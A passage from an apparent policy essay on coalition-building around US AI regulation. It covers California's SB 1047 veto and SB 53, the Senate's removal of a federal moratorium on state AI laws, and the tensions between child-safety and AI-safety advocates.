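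The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Many people in AI ethics would recognise that objection. The bill's main duties did little to address biased decisions, so people worried about them had little reason to fight for it.

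Newsom then asked Li, a prominent opponent of the first bill, and other experts to advise on frontier models. Their report influenced SB 53, which he signed a year later. The new law was a compromise that dropped the most contested duties, including the shutdown requirement. This brought supporters and critics of frontier regulation closer together, but the law added no protection against discrimination and so did little to connect concerns about present harms with concerns about future risks.

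A much broader coalition formed in 2025 against federal pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban threatened laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as future laws on frontier models. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child safety and AI safety groups. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

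This case was almost ideal for an incompletely theorized agreement because the allies only had to delete a clause. Each could keep the state laws it cared about, nobody had to rank the harms, and the deletion left no new text for a court to interpret.

The coalition had nearly lost an important member two days earlier. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading supporter of child-safety legislation, had provisionally accepted a five-year ban with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists. She withdrew after critics said the exceptions were too weak, and she insisted that Congress pass national protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked state laws. She might therefore have accepted a ban that still blocked state laws on catastrophic risk if its exception for children had been stronger.

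President Trump's executive order of December 2025 made that possibility more concrete. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law that would override many of them but spare those on child safety. If Congress passed such a law, child-safety groups would lose one of their main reasons to help defend laws like SB 53. New York and Illinois still went ahead with their frontier-model laws in 2026.

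AI safety campaigners have good reason to keep child-safety groups as allies, since messages about children were among the most persuasive in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. But New York put its protections for minors and its rules on catastrophic risk in separate laws, so either group could abandon the other's law without endangering its own. A single law would tie the groups together more firmly, but it would also give every company that disliked either half a reason to oppose the whole. That kind of opposition defeated Colorado's original law.
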